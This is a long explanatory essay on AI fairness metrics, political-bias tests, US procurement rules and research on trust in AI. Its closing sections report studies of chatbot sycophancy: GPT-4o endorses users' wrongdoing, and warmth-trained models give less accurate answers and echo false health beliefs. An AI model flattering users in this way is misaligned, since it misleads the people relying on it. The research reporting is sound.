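Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are unsuitable, perhaps because fewer people in group A hold a certificate the job requires. In both groups, the tool rejects 60% of the unsuitable applicants (its true positive rate), and 80% of the applicants it rejects are unsuitable (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
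|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly rejected | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly rejected | 75 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 75 of 500, or 15% | 30 of 800, or 3.75% |
| Share let through | 62.5% | 85% |

A suitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be rejected as one from group B, although the tool is equally precise for both groups and rejects the same share of unsuitable applicants in each. The selection rates also differ, and their impact ratio of 0.74 would fail the four-fifths rule.

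In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that this is not an accident of particular numbers. Let p be the share of a group who are unsuitable. The tool rightly rejects p × the true positive rate, as a share of the whole group. At a precision of 0.8, one wrong rejection comes with every four right ones, and in general there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong rejections for each right one. Multiplying these gives the wrong rejections as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who are suitable, gives

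false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375 for group B. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ.

The company can equalize the false positive rates, but doing so creates another inequality. It could lower group A's rate to 3.75% by rejecting far fewer people from group A, but at the same precision the tool would then catch only 15% of group A's unsuitable applicants, compared with 60% of group B's. Or it could wrongly reject 90 more suitable people from group B. The error rates would then be equal, but half of group B's rejections would be mistakes, and nobody in group A would be better off.

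The conflict disappears if both groups have the same share of unsuitable applicants, and it is small if the shares are close. With p at 0.20 and 0.22, the false positive rates would be 3.75% and 4.2%. Precision and error rates can also match if the tool never rejects a suitable person, though the selection rates would still differ.

The result also concerns only exact equality, so a company can instead promise a minimum standard for every group. One of Ferrario's example commitments was a false positive rate of no more than 7.5% in any group. The tool already meets that standard for group B, and would meet it for group A if it wrongly rejected 37 people there instead of 75. No theorem rules this out, but it would take a more accurate tool, which may need better data on group A.

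### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that Black and White defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

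Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. In the records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders high-risk. Some critics said ProPublica had set the high-risk cutoff too low, but a significant gap remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

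The identity takes the 51% and 39% as given, but they are rates of recorded reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people, the true difference in reoffending may be smaller, and a program that looks equally precise for both groups may not be. The ranking tool has the same problem if "unsuitable" means rated low by a prejudiced manager.

### Choosing a measure for a reason

Defenders of lists of requirements can reply, as they do when two requirements conflict, that engineers should choose according to each product's use. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", but also gives reasons to prefer one measure over another for a particular use. Equal selection rates suit hiring and university admissions, where the law may require them or people may want them, but are hard to justify for predicting crime.

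Which errors matter most also depends on what happens to the people a system flags. Suppose a high-risk label adds twelve months to a sentence, and Black defendants who would not reoffend get the label 20 percentage points more often than White defendants who would not. On average they will serve 2.4 months longer for no good reason, so a court should worry about the false positive rate. If the label brought help with housing instead, a false positive would do little harm, and the concern would be the people the system missed. Likewise, a hospital group that uses the tool to reject people should look first at how many suitable applicants it rejects from each group.

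The choice is therefore still engineering, but it limits what the company can honestly promise. The company can say that the tool wrongly rejects no more than 7.5% of suitable applicants in any group it tested, but not that the tool is free of bias, because a critic can almost always find a measure on which the groups differ. Whoever picks the measure also decides which applicants will bear the tool's mistakes, so Laux and colleagues' objection to letting the seller decide which risks are acceptable applies here too.

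### How people judge fairness when groups differ

A company might hope to settle the matter by asking people what they consider fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, did this with an imaginary hospital system that detects cancer. They told participants how accurate the system was when engineers trained it on each race separately, and how much data there was for each race. Participants then rated the fairness of three versions trained on both races, from 1 to 7. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and the choices were these:

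| Final version | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each race at its own level | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred versions that kept the races equal. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, the version that preserved the difference got the highest average rating. It clearly outscored the version with both races at the average, but its lead over the version with both at the higher level was statistically weak.

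This is an odd result, because 88% accuracy for both races helps Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models' accuracy as a baseline for judging the alternatives. Some may have thought that 88% for both was too good to be true.

Participants also seemed to care about what had caused a gap. When Race A had better results and three or twenty times as much data, they showed no significant preference among the versions. When Race A had worse results despite having more data, they were more willing to accept the gap, presumably because cancer seemed harder to detect in that group.

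Their judgements don't follow any formal measure, because every such measure depends only on results. Two applicants who read the same impact ratio could reasonably disagree about it if one thinks it reflects a missing certificate and the other thinks it reflects prejudiced ratings. The company would have to explain the cause of the gap as well as publish its size.

The study is a weak guide to what the public thinks. Of the 380 people who began the survey in the winter of 2023–24, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers kept only 85 after removing hurried or inconsistent answers. Most of the 85 had some technical background. Participants compared accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether they would choose equal selection rates, equal error rates or equal precision.

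### Gemini's images

In February 2024, Google's AI model Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War, and of popes and American Founding Fathers who were not White men. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company explained that it had adjusted the system to show a range of people, but had failed to account for requests where this was clearly wrong.

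Google was trying to correct a real bias, since image generators asked for "a doctor" tended to draw White men. But it mistakenly applied the correction to requests that have a right answer. Nearly everyone agreed that the pictures of soldiers were wrong, and engineers can separate a request for "a doctor" from a request for a particular historical group. Most political questions are harder because they have no agreed right answer to compare with the model's.

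### Tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests for political bias, but they define it differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A question about the US border, for example, may include the phrase "racist border militarization" or the claim that the country is "being invaded". Another OpenAI model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

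The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote did not score zero. Neutral questions produced little bias, and strongly liberal questions produced more than strongly conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share of US conversations with Claude that touch on politics or social issues at 5.75%, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that this share rose to about 10% on Election Day. If ChatGPT's share were also 5.75%, OpenAI's estimate would still imply bias in fewer than 0.2% of political responses.

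Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats opposing political views symmetrically. Researchers give the model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health policy and a case for the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. It also measured how often an answer acknowledged the other side.

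| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Gemini came first on one measure and Llama came last, but Llama beat Gemini on the other. Buyers would rank these products differently depending on which measure they used to define bias, much as courts could judge COMPAS differently.

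Anthropic's model grades Anthropic's models in this test, which is a reason to suspect the results. But when GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The remaining disagreements were partly about how to define even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

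Anthropic's scores have since risen. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. By October the company had reported 99% for its three 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find out how many pairs that run used or what graded them.

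A high score means that a model treats opposite requests alike, which is worth having, but not that it answers questions neutrally. Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post tested neutrality with more than two dozen policy questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments, while Google's model gave both sides more than 90% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%.

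OpenAI said it could not reproduce the result. The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second argument, and Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way. The word limit can't fully explain the result, because Google's model gave both sides within it. But a model can be one-sided in 30 words and balanced in 300, so OpenAI's low estimate and the Post's high one may both be accurate for the conditions each tested.

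### The American rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It cites the pictures of popes and Founding Fathers without naming Google. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids it from manipulating its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

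The principles can conflict. A truthful answer to whether vaccines cause autism is one-sided, and some people will hear it as partisan. The definition of neutrality is also contested. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, so one government could see a correction as removing bias while another sees it as adding bias. The order eases this problem by allowing developers to build in a political judgement if users can readily find out about it. Vendors can comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, and disclosure is easier to judge than neutrality.

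The White House budget office (OMB) took the same approach in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. They may ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts, but the memo sets no pass mark. They may also ask whether the company changed its model to comply with a foreign government's rules, which could include the EU's AI Act. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says the memo reads like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

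Writing the principles into contracts proved difficult. A March 2026 draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance. The June draft removed that qualification and required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined three other groups in calling the requirements "ill-defined". Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

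The version GSA issued in the autumn mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgements. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) explains that a contractor now has to make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that three weeks later the Pentagon told its buyers the original principles were mandatory and gave them contract templates to adapt. A company selling the same model to both could therefore sign two contracts that describe "unbiased" differently.

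After fifteen months of drafting, the civilian contracts require vendors to make an effort and the government's guidance requires them to provide documents, but neither sets a result that a model must achieve. That is probably wise, because a pass mark would have made one contested definition of bias official. But a vendor can meet the rules without anyone having established that its model is neutral.

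### Whether one product can seem unbiased to everyone

Some evidence suggests that people want the same thing from a chatbot even when they disagree about politics. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers showed answers from older models to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Schaul that people liked answers that described all the arguments, and preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. If that holds for current models, a company could make its product seem fairer to both sides by having it explain the arguments of each.

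Trying to seem neutral has drawbacks. Google's model was the only one in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquering other countries to take their resources. Some people will think a fair-minded answer includes that argument, while others will think including it makes conquest look respectable. Schaul also reports that many scholars think a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. A company that aims to seem neutral also has a reason to present two sides where the evidence supports only one.

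OpenAI's answer is to let users adjust the product. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says ChatGPT should be "objective by default, with the user in control", and its *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that change ChatGPT's tone and phrasing but not the facts. Other companies sell separate products to separate audiences. The social media site Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on conservative principles, though in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that pressure on companies to please the administration would undermine trust too.

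Adjustable settings may satisfy people who use a chatbot on their own, because one person's settings don't affect anyone else's answers. Such settings can't help with the ranking tool, because four hundred applicants are competing for one post and the hospital group can't give each of them the measure of fairness they prefer.

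## Whether fairness and openness earn trust

If the software company chose a measure of fairness, changed its ranking tool to meet it, and published the results, it would probably expect recruiters and applicants to trust the tool more. People who favour lists of requirements, calibrated trust or outside audits rely on a similar assumption. If that assumption is wrong, their work could make a product better without changing what anyone thinks of it.

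The evidence is mixed. People seem to trust a system less when they see it treat groups unequally, and a certificate often makes them trust an unfamiliar product more. But they tend to trust someone less for admitting to using AI.

### Learning about a system's bias

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) varied the quality of the labels that participants saw on a system's training data (a label might be "good hire" on an old CV). Some participants also saw the system perform, with or without bias. Good labelling made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system, but not when the system showed bias. An impressive datasheet might reassure a hospital group until the group's own figures showed that few women were getting interviews.

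*Trust in AI* (2024), a review, gives evidence in the other direction. It describes research in which people saw a fairer system as fairer and then trusted it more. It also reports that when a task seems to need human judgement, people consider human decisions fairer than an algorithm's, and so more trustworthy. Choosing staff is probably such a task, so a ranking tool may start at a disadvantage however good its impact ratios are.

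Trust can also affect perceived fairness, because people who already trust AI may be slower to see unfairness. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a biased model. Depending on the participant, the model used either a protected characteristic directly or a proxy for one. People who trusted AI more in general rated the proxy model as fairer and were less likely to notice its bias. Trust made no significant difference to fairness ratings of the model that used the characteristic directly.

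The recruiters who trust a ranking tool most may therefore be the worst placed to notice that it marks down mothers for career gaps.

The professionals interviewed for *Beyond the algorithm* thought distrust was reasonable in communities that repeatedly face biased or unexplained decisions. Some added that claims of neutrality increase distrust, because people compare them with their own experience and conclude that technical language is hiding discrimination. These are professionals' impressions of how other people feel, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

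### A market with hidden faults

Openness might also earn trust by helping buyers tell good products from bad ones. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when they can't, using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons". Suppose a carefully tested ranking tool costs £7,000 a year to provide and is worth £10,000 to a hospital group, while a carelessly tested one costs £1,000 and is worth £2,000. If half the tools on sale are carelessly tested and buyers can't tell which, a tool is worth £6,000 on average, so buyers won't pay more than that. The careful companies lose money and leave the market. Once buyers find that only carelessly tested tools remain, they offer no more than £2,000.

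Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people behave in such a market. They paid 330 people to make 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer had been right, but ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

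Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score, which was an imperfect guide because a third of the lemons scored as high as the good systems. These are the chances of a right answer from a system picked at random:

| Lemons among the ten | Any system | A system with a high score |
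|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six lemons, people should therefore use AI only if they can see the scores. With nine, they should avoid AI even if they can see the scores, because three of the four high-scoring systems are lemons.

Participants adjusted much less than that. With and without scores combined, they delegated about 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were lemons, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. They used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned little over the 30 rounds.

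Seeing the scores did not significantly change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. With the scores, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten when there were three low-quality systems, and 0.8 more when there were six. There was no clear gain when there were nine.

Another 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's data, which let them identify the one good system with certainty. They used AI for 58% of decisions, far more than the people with less information, but still got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

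Disclosure helped people mainly by showing them which systems to avoid, which is a good reason to require it. But a company that publishes its test results to win over reluctant customers may be disappointed. The experiment measured use rather than trust, and the disclosed scores did not cover fairness. Prices were also fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether good sellers would leave the market.

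### Certification labels

A certification label spares applicants the figures and tells them only that somebody competent has checked.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in both from 0 to 100, read about an existing label for digital services, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes uses.

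These gains may overstate the label's effect, because participants rated the same thing twice, with the label introduced in between, and could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In separate interviews with 12 people, 11 said the label's security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction", the category that covers equal treatment. Some interviewees also wanted to know how accurate a system was and worried that a label without this information could encourage blind trust.

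de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by comparing separate groups. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an invented AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI and some did not. The third experiment also included an invented music recommender. The table shows how much higher trust was with the label, on seven-point scales.

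| Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 |
| 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 |
| The same 232 | Listing the EU group's seven requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 |
| 846, mostly in the UK | Listing the seven requirements | about +0.8 | about +0.9 |

The last row is the best guide because its sample resembled the UK population, whereas the researchers recruited the first two samples through social media and direct messages. The effect in the last sample was still substantial, and about as large for music as for jobs. However, the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which may have lowered their trust and widened the gap.

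People who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less, which is further evidence of such a penalty. A small company with a fair ranking tool but no money for an audit could lose trust because a competitor paid for one, even though its own tool had not changed.

Labels can also have more than one level, like the nutrition scores on European food. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants with a green, yellow or red light for trustworthiness, or with no label. Participants trusted products with a green light most and those with a red light least, and they rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust.

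If buyers behave this way in shops, the maker of a product that deserves a red label is better off leaving it unlabelled. Under a voluntary scheme, most labels would then be green, and buyers would assume the worst products were average. This is a good argument for making labels compulsory wherever the risks are serious.

The colours did not affect what people thought of the brands. That seems to count against the idea that people who trust a product are really trusting its maker, but the brands were invented names that participants had seen for only a few seconds.

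Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the view that trust depends on institutions. It may also help explain why de Almeida and colleagues found larger effects, since they told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. An applicant who sees an unfamiliar seal on a form doesn't get that information.

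Calling AI "trustworthy" may have little effect on people's trust without a certificate to back it up. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), people who read about "trustworthy" AI in cars were not significantly more likely to agree that the AI doesn't abuse the information and advantage it has over its users. This result doesn't support some philosophers' fear that the term misleads people about what machines are, but it concerns only one survey question.

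None of these experiments shows that labels lead people to trust the right products. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, and MyJob does not exist, so participants were responding to the label alone. A label would have raised trust in a biased tool just as much. Whether the extra trust is deserved depends on how well the people who award the label judge the product.

### Admitting to the use of AI

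Companies can also be open about using AI at all. The AI Act will require the hospital group to do this, and many universities and publishers ask people to declare their use of AI.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. The experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others, and in every one, people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who didn't. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

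Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann think using AI makes work seem less legitimate. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, breaks this into three doubts: whether the person is working in the normal way, whether they are committed to the task, and whether the work is authentically theirs.

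Silence is risky too, because trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Suppose a professor loses 16 points of trust by admitting it and 25 by being exposed (the second figure is invented). A professor who cared only about students' trust would stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above 16 ÷ 25, or 64%. If few people ever get caught, those who disclose lose more trust on average than those who stay silent, which is a reason not to leave disclosure to individuals.

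The loss of trust after AI use is disclosed may be partly justified, so it doesn't prove that the public punishes honesty. A student who learns that software graded an essay has learned something relevant about how carefully the professor read it. To show that the loss was undeserved, researchers would also have to measure whether the grading was any worse. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* reports that the researchers don't know whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

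These experiments mostly concern people or organisations that use AI for work others expect humans to do. The results are less relevant to a company that sells an AI product, since its customers already know what they are buying. The hospital group's position is closer to the professor's, so when it tells applicants that software scored their CVs, it should expect some of them to trust it less.

### Labels on text

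Experiments with text can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the writing's quality, because researchers can label the same words as human or AI. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written by either professionals or a language model. They labelled some of each as human and some as AI, without telling participants that the labels could be wrong. People trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text. They also trusted text more when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI, whoever had written it. If a clinic replaced its leaflets with better ones written by AI and said so, the label might cancel some of the trust gained from the better writing.

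Expertise doesn't seem to stop readers from judging a text by who they think wrote it. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in machine learning or related fields to judge summaries of research papers. They couldn't reliably tell which ones a model had written, though they were confident they could, and their guesses about the author affected how clear and credible they found the text. They gave the best ratings to summaries that a person had written and a model had edited. Summaries written entirely by the model came last, but that model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and a current model might do better.

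The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested disclosures on news articles written with the help of AI. A detailed account reduced readers' trust, but a single line did not. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted to see the details on request. Both kinds of disclosure led readers to check sources more often, especially the detailed one.

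This is discouraging for a publisher, because trust was the main influence on whether readers chose to subscribe. But it looks more like success if the goal is for trust to match performance, since readers became more careful and got the information they had asked for.

### What surveys of trust measure

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it much. For a 2025 study, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% of respondents, about three in ten regular users, used AI without being willing to trust it.

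American polls show a similar mixture. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In the same poll, 21% said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys of Americans with differently worded questions about AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

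Use of a product can grow while trust in it stays low, because people have many reasons to rely on something they don't trust. An employer may require it, as the hospital group requires its recruiters to use the ranking tool. The stakes may be small, or the user may intend to check the answer. Some people have no better option, like the customers of Baier's poisoned shop.

The mix of users also changes. Suppose 40 people in a town use AI and 30 of them trust it. Then 30 more people start using it, mostly because of their jobs, and only six of them trust it. The share of users who trust AI falls from 75% to 51%, though nobody has changed their mind.

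Questions about "AI" also combine very different things. Someone may fear that future systems will escape human control, want chatbots kept out of schools, and happily follow a route planner. In a September Quinnipiac poll included in Our World in Data's comparison, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A software company can learn almost nothing about its CV-ranking tool from that figure. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, trust before any label differed by 17 points between the high-stakes and low-stakes uses, even though the same people answered in the same session. One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance.

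General attitudes to AI have some influence. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people who trusted AI more overall gave higher ratings to products without a label. They also trusted green-labelled products more, and red-labelled ones less, than other people did. A survey of general attitudes may therefore help predict how people will treat a product they know nothing about, but it is a poor guide once they have specific information.

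It is also hard to tell from surveys why people distrust AI. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports a survey of 100 students, 89% of whom agreed that AI can be biased. Only 16% were comfortable with AI in hiring, and 10% found AI video interviews acceptable. The paper subtracts average trust from average awareness of bias to get a gap of 57 percentage points, but this number has no clear meaning because the questions measure different things. It also doesn't show that knowing about bias caused the distrust. Students might dislike AI interviews because talking to a machine is unpleasant, which would still be true if the interviews were perfectly fair.

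### Which links the evidence supports

The best-supported finding is that admitting to using AI lowers trust in whoever admits it. This appeared in 13 experiments with many kinds of people and tasks, and it held even among people who like technology. There is also fairly good evidence that certification labels moderately raise trust among members of the public judging products they have never used, though the gain probably depends on whether they trust the issuer. Nobody in the label experiments went on to use a certified product, so the experiments don't show whether the trust would last after the product's first obvious mistake.

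Evidence that fairness earns trust is weaker. Visible bias can reduce trust in a product, but fairness increases trust only if people can see it, and a recruiter who reads one CV at a time usually can't. The software company should therefore expect its work on bias to prevent a loss of trust more than to increase trust.

There is hardly any evidence about applicants' trust. The participants who imagined applying through MyJob rated it before hearing whether they had an interview. Someone who has just been rejected may care much less about the label, and researchers would have to ask real applicants after the decision to find out.

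## Whether trust can be raised without being deserved

In the label experiments, a certificate or a green light raised trust in products that didn't exist. Flattery, a warm tone, long answers and explanations with no content may also raise trust in real products. If so, a company can engineer trust without improving the product, and a high trust score is poor evidence that the product deserves trust.

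An experiment on such a feature would ideally measure what users say about the product, what they do with its advice, and whether the feature makes the product worse. Few experiments measure all three.

### A robot that had already failed

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 people follow a guide robot through a building. The robot guided half of them badly. Minutes later the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and all 26 followed the robot.

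The students followed the robot, but their reasons are less clear. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* gives other explanations the researchers considered. The students may not have felt in danger, or may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In the building, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

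### Flattery

Researchers call a chatbot's excessive agreement with its users sycophancy. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and added that the lack of bins was unfortunate.

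In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

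People reported 8% to 9% more trust in the flattering version and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, which was the closest thing to a measure of behaviour. Among people who had received flattering advice, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Two of the experiments used imagined disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking, so the flattering advice was bad by that standard. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so it is unclear whether the flattering advice was worse. The experiments also had no neutral version, so some of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemns whatever they did. The researchers had found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

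In one experiment, researchers told some participants that advice came from a person and others that it came from AI. People trusted the advice less when they thought AI had written it, but flattery influenced them just as much. Disclosing the use of AI can therefore reduce users' trust without protecting them from flattery. Users also struggle to spot flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants described the flattering and disapproving versions as objective about equally often.

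### Warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style while keeping their content. They tested the original and warm versions on questions with known answers, including medical ones. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad.

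The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives an example. When someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax. A model trained to be warm might instead call coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

Retraining a model in any style can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt replies. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, which suggests that the warm style caused the warm models' extra errors. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the damage.

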